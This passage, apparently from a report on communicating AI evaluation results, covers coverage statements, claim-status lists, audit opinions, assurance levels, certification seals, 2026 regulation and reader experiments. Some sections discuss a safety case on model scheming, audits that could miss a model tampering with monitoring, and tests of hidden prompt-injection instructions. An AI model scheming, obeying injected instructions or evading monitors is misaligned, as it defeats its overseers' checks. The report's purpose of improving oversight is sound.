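| Changes that void the result | A new model, new instructions from the developer, or any new tool or permission. The result expires on 4 March 2027 in any case. |

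A buyer can now make decisions that "no issues found" did not support. A company that receives mail in Spanish knows it needs another test. An administrator who plans to connect the assistant to the company's calendar knows this would void the result. A buyer who considers 10 leaks per 1,000 attacks too many can ask for a larger test or keep the assistant away from sensitive mailboxes.

The firm should also state who paid for the work. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, lists potential conflicts of interest among the minimum contents of an evaluation report. The others are the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, and the limits on interpreting the result.

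A marketplace scanner's verdict needs less space to describe the attacker and more to report the scanner's error rates. Its two sentences might be: "Scanner 4.1 read all 12 files in version 1.3 of this skill on 4 December 2026 and found none of the patterns it looks for. When people last checked a random sample of skills that had passed, about 1 in 40 was unsafe." The marketplace can reuse the second sentence for every skill that passes until it checks a new sample, so the longer label would add little work.

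### Separate claims instead of one verdict

A product usually needs several tests, and one overall pass can hide a gap in any of them. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, the evaluation protocol introduced earlier, replaces the overall pass or fail with a list of claims. Each entry has a question, a set of permitted answers and a "forbidden inference", a conclusion that readers must not draw from it. For example, the forbidden inference for the entry confirming that the test ran properly is that the test was a scientific success.

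The protocol was designed for systems whose own behaviour determines what the evaluator can observe. If an AI agent never uses its payment tool during a test, the test provides no evidence about payments, however long it runs. The evaluator therefore gives no score when there is too little evidence. In the paper's simulation, this happened for 18 of 72 combinations of component and operating condition. An overall score would have counted those 18 as passes or failures, or left them out without the reader knowing.

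Separate entries can also keep readers from mistaking correct alarms for false ones. A detector in the simulation was meant to notice when conditions differed from those used to set it up. It raised alarms in 29 of 45 runs that contained no fault. All 29 were runs where conditions differed, and it raised no alarms in the 15 runs where conditions matched. Without separate entries, the 29 alarms could be read as a false-alarm rate of 64%.

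Srivastava proposes four possible statuses for a claim: supported, refuted, unresolved and not applicable. If a claim concerns a rate, it counts as supported only if the upper bound is within a limit set before the test. Applied to the email assistant, with one extra test added, the list could look like this:

| Claim | Status | Evidence | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in English emails succeed in no more than 2% of attempts | Supported | 0 of 300 succeeded; upper bound 1.0% | Resistance to attackers who adapt |
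| The assistant fails to ask before mailing a new address in no more than 0.1% of cases | Unresolved | 0 failures in 150 trials; upper bound 2.0% | That the check is unreliable |
| Hidden instructions in attachments succeed in no more than 2% of attempts | Unresolved | No test | That attachments are dangerous |
| The assistant cannot make payments without approval | Not applicable | It has no payment tool | What would happen if someone added one |

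The check before mailing a new address never failed in 150 trials, but its status is "unresolved" because that is far too few trials to show a failure rate below the 0.1% limit. With a binary label, it would probably have been marked as a pass.

Someone still has to decide which of the listed claims are essential, and a reader in a hurry may simply count those marked "supported". Srivastava would not allow full deployment while a claim linked to severe or irreversible harm is unresolved, but would still allow restricted use if a tested safeguard outside the model prevented that harm from reaching people. Both proposals are untested in practice. The simulation showed that an evaluator can follow the protocol, but it involved only one simulated system and no readers.

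### Reporting standards for dangerous-capability tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public standard for this kind of reporting. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and draws on advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: relevance to a threat, construction of the test, elicitation, the model's results, comparison with people, and interpretation. A reader can judge whether a report meets each criterion fully, partly or not at all.

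STREAM asks developers to state which scores would show that a dangerous capability is absent or present, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In one of its model texts, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because novices score 60%. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so further testing is needed.

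The standard applies only to reporting, so a report can meet every criterion and still describe a poor test or a dangerous model. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe.

Reed and colleagues compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, which did not exist when the developers wrote them. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are all now old models. The reports were among the most detailed available, yet all three completely missed the same seven of the 23 criteria. None gave an example question, full details of the elicitation, or a specific result that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Mowshowitz objected to the last of these omissions in the verdict on Mythos 5.2.

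Omissions like these can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead of them on three of the six tests and possibly level on the other three. The experts had answered a harder version of one test, so that comparison is rough.

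NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide for automated tests until 31 March 2026. AAIMES Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which an international network of government evaluators released in July, also covers automated tests but leaves out red-team testing, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. STREAM's first version leaves out red-team testing too. A firm that tests an email assistant against attackers can borrow useful fields from these documents, but none is a complete template.

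Ordinary benchmark results are often poorly documented too. EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* finds that 78% of the results in its public collection omit at least one set-up detail needed to repeat the test. The most common omissions are the limit on answer length and the settings that control how the model chooses its words. Either can affect the score, for example if the model reaches the length limit before it gives an answer.

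### Unread statements and legal cover

One objection is that nobody will read all this. Length does have drawbacks. People in the COVID-19 experiment rated New Zealand's thorough wording as harder to understand, even though it left the fewest of them falsely certain. The trials by Holst and colleagues also suggest that too many caveats can make sound evidence look worthless.

The short version therefore has to be enough on its own. The experiment by Batteux and colleagues suggests that one short sentence can provide much of the benefit. The two-sentence statement should include the most important gap and appear wherever the reader makes the decision, such as beside the install button. If the page shows only "pass" and the gap is in a linked report, most users will never learn about it.

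The full version is for people with more time or more to lose, such as a company's security team. Its contents can also differ by audience. ISED recommends giving the public enough to understand a result, trusted bodies the sensitive details, and the developer full details of vulnerabilities. STREAM lets a developer withhold hazardous details if an independent organisation has seen them and confirms this in the report. Software can also use some fields. For example, a marketplace could automatically withdraw a pass when the version number changes or the expiry date arrives.

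Critics may also object that a list of gaps protects the vendor more than the buyer. A vendor could write "attachments not tested", sell the assistant to law firms that receive contracts as attachments, and cite that statement in its defense after a leak. It could also bury that gap among forty trivial ones.

Better wording can prevent some of this. McCaslin and colleagues tried to rule out superficial compliance by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. They ask what experience the question writers had and whether anyone independently checked the answers, rather than whether a report describes how the test was developed. A buyer can do the same by writing a list of conditions and asking the vendor to mark each one "tested" or "not tested", so that the vendor no longer chooses which gaps to mention.

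Wording alone will not help if the vendor loses nothing by leaving a gap in its testing. Srivastava's rules would limit deployment while a claim is unresolved, and they do not count passing a risk to someone else as reducing it. Vendors might hide gaps to avoid these limits, which is another reason for buyers to supply the list. But the rules would also encourage vendors to run the missing tests. If two days of work would show whether hidden instructions in attachments succeed, the vendor should do that work before it sells the assistant to a law firm.

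## Third-party audits and certificates

A vendor can fill in a coverage statement carelessly or dishonestly, and most buyers cannot check it, but an auditor can do so for them. Suppose a law firm is considering version 2.4 of the invented email assistant, which resisted all 300 attacks in its test. An auditor could confirm that the testers ran all 300 and reported every result, and that version 2.4 is the version on sale. The audit would make a false or selective test report less likely, but it would not lower the upper bound of 1%, because it adds no new attacks.

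How much the opinion adds depends partly on who pays the auditor. Companies usually choose and pay their own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how this arrangement affected pollution audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random selection of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors falsely reported far fewer plants as compliant, and the plants cut their emissions. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show how much each one helped.

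Independence may be harder to achieve in AI. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending on any single client. Other professions set the warning level at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client, but so few companies build the most advanced ("frontier") models that a specialist auditor could easily get a larger share from one of them.

The scope of the audit matters as much as the auditor's honesty. An auditor may correctly find that a company controls its flagship product well, while its staff use an internal model with broader permissions and weaker controls. Access matters too, because an auditor who sees only policy documents cannot tell whether anyone follows them. Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count a refusal of access against the company unless it has a good reason.

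### What financial auditors promise

Financial auditors provide two standard levels of assurance. A full audit gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. The auditor gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. A cheaper review, which consists mainly of questioning staff and analysing the figures, gives limited assurance. The reviewer states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to affect a reader's decisions.

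"Nothing came to our attention" has the same weakness as "no issues found", and a reader who doesn't know that the phrase signals a limited review may mistake it for the conclusion of a full audit.

Financial auditors also have four standard opinions, which an AI auditor could adapt. The examples for the email assistant are invented.

| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | Equivalent for the email assistant |
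|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, or "clean" | The accounts are free of material error | "The test report is accurate in all important respects." |
| Qualified | The accounts are sound except for one limited problem, or one area that the auditor could not check | "The report is accurate, except that we could not confirm which version the testers used in 40 of the 300 attempts." |
| Adverse | Material errors affect the accounts as a whole | "The report is misleading because it leaves out most of the attacks that worked." |
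| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the gap could affect the accounts as a whole | "The developer did not show us the test records, so we give no opinion." |

In auditing, a "qualified" opinion is one with an exception attached. Readers outside the field may think it means the opinion of a qualified person, so an AI auditor should write "accurate except for" and name the exception.

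Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what people think an audit guarantees and what it actually guarantees. A clean opinion on the accounts does not mean that the company is well run, will survive the year or has no dishonest employees. Better wording can close only part of the gap. Brenda Porter's *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993), which surveyed people in New Zealand, attributed about a third of it to unreasonable expectations. About half came from standards that required less of auditors than the public could reasonably expect, and the rest from audit work that people considered substandard.

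The same gap appeared when accountants began to certify websites. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal for a site's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, although the accountants hadn't checked the products. Readers of AI audits can similarly mistake an opinion that a developer followed its safety policy for an opinion that its model is safe.

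### Assurance levels for frontier AI

In January 2026, Brundage, of the auditing research organisation AVERI, and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ in how long the auditors work, how much they can see and how much they rely on the company's own claims.

| Level | Typical duration | Example of a finding it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides |
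| AAL-2, moderate | Months | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The company has not trained any undisclosed model above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company is keeping to a limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | New methods of evasion; compromised hardware |

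At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, and some other professions would not call the result an audit. Brundage and colleagues still recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because it is better than self-assessment alone. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They did not consider the two highest levels feasible at the time. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels.

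These levels describe the auditor's confidence in a conclusion, so a high level can accompany a finding that a company's safeguards are very poor. A buyer who sees "audited to AAL-2" in an advertisement could easily mistake it for a safety grade, so the conclusion should always appear beside the level.

Companies can often fix problems before the auditor publishes, so a clean public report may also follow an audit that found many faults. The fixes are good for safety, but readers learn little about how the company performs when no audit is due. A report could solve this by listing the important problems the company corrected during the audit.

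*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to report the context of an evaluation. The card covers the auditor's identity, the scope and methods of the evaluation, the auditor's access and resources, the integrity of the process, and any review of the results. Most of the existing evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest or access to the model.

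Some of these entries repeat a coverage statement, but those about the auditor are new. For the email assistant, they could fit into a short paragraph:

"The developer paid us to check its test report on version 2.4. Two of us spent a week on the work. We read all the test records but did not repeat the attacks. The developer saw a draft and pointed out two factual errors, which we corrected. We give limited assurance, meaning that we found nothing to suggest that the report is materially wrong."

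### How one safety case reported its remaining doubts

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers later spent about a day a week on the case for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

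DeepMind listed several reasons why its argument might fail, which few developers do. It called these reasons important but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable, but DeepMind did not estimate their size or explain why they were acceptable. It also did not define "severe harm" in the case, so readers could not tell what level of harm the argument was meant to rule out.

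Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask a developer how confident it is in its main claim, or at least which parts of the argument it considers weakest. Ideally, reviewers should first identify the weakest parts themselves, so that the developer's answer does not influence them.

Such doubts are hard to quantify. The reviewers considered scoring the strength of DeepMind's evidence numerically but published no point estimates, because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They used five verbal categories instead. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did not robustly show the stealth of a highly skilled human on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They did not assess overall confidence in the case, because they thought this had little value until DeepMind had repaired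 the argument.

Even without numbers, the two ratings help someone deciding where to deploy the model, because they show that the main weakness is in inferring its behavior in real use from its test results. The decision maker could ask for more realistic tests or add safeguards that do not depend on that inference.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended. The request to name the weakest part is reasonable in either case, and meeting it takes little effort. The firm that tested the email assistant could write, "The weakest part of our argument is the assumption that our 300 emails resemble real attacks. If real attacks are harder to resist, the true failure rate could be well above 1%."

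### Whether certificates raise trust in AI

Most users will never read an audit report, but they may see a certificate or seal based on one. Experiments have had mixed results on whether these marks make people trust an AI system more.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) found in a survey of 302 people that a label increased participants' stated trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. In interviews with 12 other people, labels eased concerns about privacy more readily than concerns about how well the AI worked.

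*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024) found that a seal had no general effect on trust, although trust rose among participants who trusted its issuer. The issuer also mattered to the 16 people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025). They looked at labels, similar to the energy labels on household appliances, that showed a model's accuracy and energy use. One called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true".

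In their robo-advisor study, Tausch and colleagues measured an attitude and also asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an adviser should invest. The adviser was an AI with no stated quality check, an AI certified by the German testing organisation TÜV, an AI with a mathematical proof that it followed the client's preferences, or a certified human.

| AI adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
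|---|---|---|---|
| No stated check | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

None of the differences in trust or investment was significant, but the study could have missed a moderate effect. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the certificate could have lowered the average investment by up to about €5,000 or raised it by up to about €10,000.

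The wording may also have weakened the effect. Participants in the certified group read that TÜV had checked the AI's standards and processes, but that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Most seals in use have no such disclaimer. No group saw the certificate without the disclaimer, so the study cannot show whether it prevented over-trust.

The verified group rated their understanding of the adviser at 3.30 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.95 in the group with no stated check. Tausch and colleagues measured only how well participants felt they understood the adviser, so the verified group may not have understood it any better. The investment's result affected trust much more than the check did. Ratings of the adviser differed substantially between participants who learned that the investment had gained value over five imaginary years and those who learned that it had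 lost value.

The wording of a label can influence some beliefs about an AI system without changing others. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, randomly assigned 478 people to read about driver-assistance AI described with one of those two words. The wording did not significantly affect their confidence in using the AI, how much they blamed it in specific scenarios or their overall acceptance of it. But those who read "trustworthy" expected the AI to be easier to use and rated it as more benevolent. If the label leads people to think a parking aid cares about them, it has misled them. The experiment had no group without a label, so it cannot show whether either word raises trust compared with no label.

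All four studies measured how much people trusted an AI, but not whether that trust was well placed. This matters because a certificate can raise trust while making decisions worse. Suppose people install 70% of safe assistants and 30% of unsafe ones. If putting a seal on every assistant raises these figures to 90% and 60%, people trust the assistants more, but they install twice as many unsafe ones and are worse at telling the two kinds apart.

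To measure well-placed trust, researchers would have to show people systems whose safety the researchers already know, and certify unsafe ones about as often as a real certifier does. In the robo-advisor study, nobody could say how much of the €100,000 a sensible person would have invested. Even the mathematical proof guaranteed only that the AI would follow the client's preferences, not that it would make money. If a study finds that certificates don't affect trust, that is therefore not necessarily a bad result, since a weak certificate should have little effect.

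### When a seal attracts the wrong applicants

A seal can even be a sign that its holder is less trustworthy. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared websites with and without a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, as judged by an independent service that tested websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than others.

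The sites with the seal were worse because of adverse selection, not because the seal changed them. The businesses with the most to gain from a seal are often the ones that people have good reason to distrust, since a well-known shop hardly needs one. If the issuer checks applicants only lightly, many of the bad ones get through.

To see how strict an issuer has to be, suppose 50 of 1,000 software vendors are untrustworthy, and 60% of them apply for a seal, compared with 20% of the trustworthy vendors. The issuer accepts all 190 trustworthy applicants and rejects some of the 30 untrustworthy ones.

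| Untrustworthy applicants rejected | Untrustworthy share of vendors with the seal | Untrustworthy share of vendors without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 2.6% |
| Two-thirds | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 5.8% |

Because untrustworthy vendors are three times as likely to apply, the issuer must reject two-thirds of them just for certified vendors to be as trustworthy as uncertified ones. A buyer who knows only that the issuer "rejects most bad applicants" can't tell whether to prefer a vendor with the seal. The issuer could help by inspecting a random sample of certified and uncertified vendors and publishing the results.

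Edelman's data are old, and the testing service measured a broader kind of trustworthiness than the privacy practices TRUSTe certified. However, lax checking was a problem. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised.

Voluntary AI certificates, especially cheap ones, could attract worse applicants. An expensive audit with deep access may attract better applicants, because a company with something to hide would risk exposure. Compulsory audits remove a company's choice of whether to be audited, though it may still choose the auditor.

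### What the rules require in late 2026

No US state requires frontier AI audits yet. Illinois has passed a requirement that starts in 2028, and the other main arrangements for outside assessment are partly or wholly voluntary.

| Arrangement | What outsiders assess | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | Models that could pose risks on a large scale, with some exceptions | The European Commission's AI Office |
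| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Large frontier developers' compliance with the act, every year from 2028 | The public, in redacted form |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (voluntary) | Whether a developer's safety controls work | An independent committee of the developer's board |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce serious risks, but it does not require them to commission an annual audit. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply. Those who sign it agree to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable.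 They send the AI Office the available external reports but have to publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so a buyer may never see what the evaluators found.

The Illinois act, signed in July 2026, requires audits of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, and the laws in California and New York have no equivalent. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones.

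Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* describes the audits as "assessing compliance with the law". An expectation gap is most likely here. The act requires a developer to write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could comply fully and still release a model that many people would consider too dangerous, particularly if its framework is vague about how much risk is acceptable. The public version of an audit report should therefore state prominently that it covers compliance, not whether the model is safe.

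OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. The developer monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties, and Mascellino mentions no commitment to publish the outside assessments.

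In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep their promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs an auditing firm that sells such assessments and could benefit from stricter rules on who may do them. The objection is still sound, because without these definitions a reader can infer little from the fact that an assessment took place.

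Some states have begun to regulate auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) reports that California has passed two laws. One asks a state agency to bring together working groups to set standards for auditors, and the other creates a public registry and bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on some of them. A registry will let a buyer confirm that an auditor is allowed to do the work, but the buyer will still need the audit report to find out what the auditor examined.

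## Choosing a format for the decision and testing it on readers

A single test result may reach a marketplace's software, a developer, a procurement officer, a board and a regulator. Each uses it for a different decision, so the writer has to choose what each sees first. The versions for these readers should all come from one record, because a writer who drafts them separately can leave bad news out of the version that matters most.

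*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that works this way, showing the same record of an AI test in two modes. The research mode lists each missing setting. The summary mode, meant for regulators and other non-technical readers, states the same gap in a sentence: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Each summary also states what the test measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff, whose feedback was mostly positive, but they have not yet systematically tested how well readers use the summaries.

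Applied to five common readers, the same approach could look like this:

| Reader | What comes first | One step below | Before accepting a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated install gate | "Allow", "hold" or "block", with the item's version and an expiry date | The findings, and the reason for any "unknown" | Check that the version matches and the date has not passed; otherwise hold the item |
| Developer who sees many results a day | One sentence on what the scan found and one on the main gap | The share of passed items that later proved unsafe | Compare the gap with the access the item will get, and review it if the two overlap |
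| Procurement officer | A coverage statement for the buyer's intended use | Counts, upper bounds and the worst category | Test the product with the buyer's own settings, and put retesting in the contract |
| Board | The decision requested, the largest plausible loss and its likelihood | The weakest part of the evidence, and any unresolved claims | Name the person responsible and the event that would reverse the approval |
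| Regulator | Each legal requirement and the evidence for it | Test records, methods and results with and without safeguards | Check that someone independent tested the risk in question |

An install gate needs a rule for every possible result, including a scan that never finished. Koc and Paz recommend keeping an item's potential risk separate from the final verdict and sending disputed cases to people. With separate fields for risk and verdict, a gate could let a skill that openly reads the user's calendar install on an ordinary laptop, but hold it on a machine that handles confidential meetings.

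A developer who receives 200 results a day and spends ten seconds on each will spend about half an hour a day reading them. Ten seconds is enough time to read two sentences, but not a page.

A procurement officer has more time and can still make demands before signing. ISED notes that a test may cover a single attempt or hundreds of rewordings of the same question, so the officer should check which is closer to the planned use. The officer also needs a second source for the supplier's own score. In the collection Reuel and colleagues examined, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Tech Policy Press' *When federal agencies pick AI vendors they are buying different policy interpretations* recommends that government buyers record the model's version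 and test its behaviour themselves, since an update can change how the model behaves.

Boards and officials may read very little. In the talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a speaker from RAND warns that a policymaker may have only a minute for a one-page summary. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports an experiment in which policymakers weighed different features of scientific evidence. The size of an effect, the local context and feasibility influenced them most, ahead of measures of the evidence's validity. If a report gives the size of a result in the first line and its limits in a later section, many readers will therefore probably act on the first line alone. Board members probably read in a similar way, though the experiment did not include them.

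Regulators can demand more than a summary. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Dombrowski, Gleave and Cundy) analysed the safety disclosures of leading AI companies and found that many results were too vague to inform policy and that the companies rarely tested their models both with and without safeguards.

### When a pass justifies skipping a review

Suppose a company wants to add a component to its AI agent. A further review would cost $2,000, and an unsafe component would cost the company $200,000. If the review catches every unsafe component, it pays when the remaining risk is higher than:

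cost of the review / loss from an unsafe component = $2,000 / $200,000 = 1%

The component has passed a scan. As in the earlier example of a scanner with 61% sensitivity and a base rate of 5%, there is still a 2.5% chance that it is unsafe. The expected loss is 2.5% of $200,000, or $5,000, so the company should pay for the review. The scan was still useful, because the expected loss before it was $10,000.

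No review catches every unsafe component. If a review catches a share r of them, the threshold rises to the cost of the review divided by the product of r and the loss. At a remaining risk of 2.5%, the $2,000 review pays for itself if it catches more than 40% of unsafe components.

If the base rate is about 2%, the remaining risk with the same scanner falls to 1%, so a clear scan could be enough for a component from a source with that base rate.

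The loss estimate must also match the scanner's definition of "unsafe", which here covers any concern that warrants human review. If only one in ten components that meet this definition would cause the $200,000 loss, the expected loss is $500 and the review is not worth its price.

A reader who knows both costs still needs the remaining risk, and most formats leave it out.

| Format | What the reader sees | What the reader can conclude |
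|---|---|---|
| Binary label | "Pass" | Nothing about the 1% threshold. A reader who takes "pass" to mean "no risk" will skip the review. |
| Numeric score | "Safety score: 96 out of 100" | Nothing reliable. A reader who takes this as a 4% risk will order the review, but only by luck. With a score of 99.5, the same reasoning would lead them to skip it. |
| Severity tier | "Risk: low" | It depends on the range. If "low" means anything up to 5%, it covers both sides of the threshold. |
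| Coverage statement | "About 1 in 40 similar components that pass this scan is unsafe. The scanner did not read the installation instructions." | The expected loss is about $5,000, so the review pays. It should start with the installation instructions. |

A label or tier with "about 1 in 40 is unsafe" printed beside it would support the same decision about whether to pay for a review. The scanner's maker could also do the arithmetic for its customers: "After this result, a $2,000 review that catches most faults is worth considering if an unsafe component would cost you more than $80,000."

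Companies should set these costs instead of leaving them to whoever handles the request. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, point out that a mistake people can blame on the use of AI may weigh especially heavily on those who approved its use. An employee who fears blame may order reviews that cost more than they save, and one with a deadline may skip reviews that are worth the money. *agent-risk* (2026), which proposes a way to assess changes to AI agents, warns that a deployer could choose a loss figure or a safety margin that favours approval. It recommends setting the figures and the decision rule before anyone reads the results.

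### Experiments that compare formats

No published experiment appears to have compared how people who decide whether to install, buy or permit AI systems respond to a pass label, a score, a tier and a coverage statement. The closest studies compare short documents with long ones, or structured documents with ordinary ones.

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a one-page card with a full report on an AI system's risks and benefits. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each participant wrote two emails, each recommending or opposing a different AI system for a supermarket, using the card for one and the report for the other. Two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

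| Participants | Email grade with the report | Email grade with the card | Average time with the report | Average time with the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The card clearly helped people find and use the information, but some participants thought it too simple for a complex decision, and 42% of developers and 42% of compliance experts preferred the report. The grades reflected how well an email argued its case, not whether its recommendation was right. A well-argued email in favour of a dangerous system could have earned full marks, so the experiment does not show whether the card reduces over-trust.

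*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real choice by asking 115 developers, designers and media professionals to choose between two AI models for a task such as subtitling broadcasts. Participants first chose from short descriptions. They then read about a past incident, read a risk report, and could change their choice. The report was either the risk section of an ordinary model card or a structured version that ranked the risks and suggested what to do about them. Each participant read both kinds of report, with different models.

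Developers and designers explained their choices better after reading the structured report. Part of that improvement may be automatic, because the graders counted the risks and remedies in each explanation and the structured report supplied both. The format made little difference to decisions. Among the 38 developers, 82% switched models after the structured report and 76% after the ordinary one, a difference of two people. Confidence also fell further after the structured report, but the extra fall was not statistically significant. Rao and colleagues had deliberately picked models with similar strengths and risks, so nobody can say whether those who switched chose better.

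*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes another short format for test results and calls for usability studies with its intended readers. Brevity may also affect trust in unexpected ways. Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a long one, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short one.

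### How to test a format on readers

A firm can run its own test before it adopts a format. It randomly assigns each reader to one version of the same verdict and asks what the result means, with a fixed set of answers:

- There is no risk.
- There is some risk, but less than 1 in 100.
- The risk is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.
- The risk is more than 1 in 10.
- The result does not tell me.

The last answer is correct when the verdict is only "pass". The firm should count the "no risk" answers separately, because that is the most dangerous mistake. It should then give readers the two costs and record whether they order the $2,000 review or install the component straight away. Answering the question may make people more careful, so half of the readers should decide first and answer afterwards.

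Each version also needs a case in which the review is a waste of money, such as a component with a remaining risk of 0.4% and an expected loss of $800. Without such a case, the format that frightened the most people would score best.

The number of readers depends on the smallest improvement the firm wants to detect. For a rise in correct answers from p₁ to p₂, the number needed for each version is roughly:

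n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 54% to 71%, the improvement that the official wording achieved in the COVID-19 experiment, takes about 125 readers per version. A firm that compares every pair of four formats needs about 190 per version, because making six comparisons raises the risk of a false positive and each comparison must therefore meet a stricter threshold. Detecting smaller effects takes many more readers. Li and colleagues would have needed about 195 people per group to detect their 14-point difference reliably, but they had fewer than half that many.

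They also found out too late that one of their questions, about precautions after isolation, was ambiguous. Many participants probably took it to mean precautions instead of isolation. A pilot test had not revealed the problem. Asking a few readers to explain each question in their own words is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

The versions should otherwise look alike. Bogucka and colleagues cite research showing that red makes people perceive more risk, so comparing a red tier with a grey coverage statement would partly test the effect of colour.

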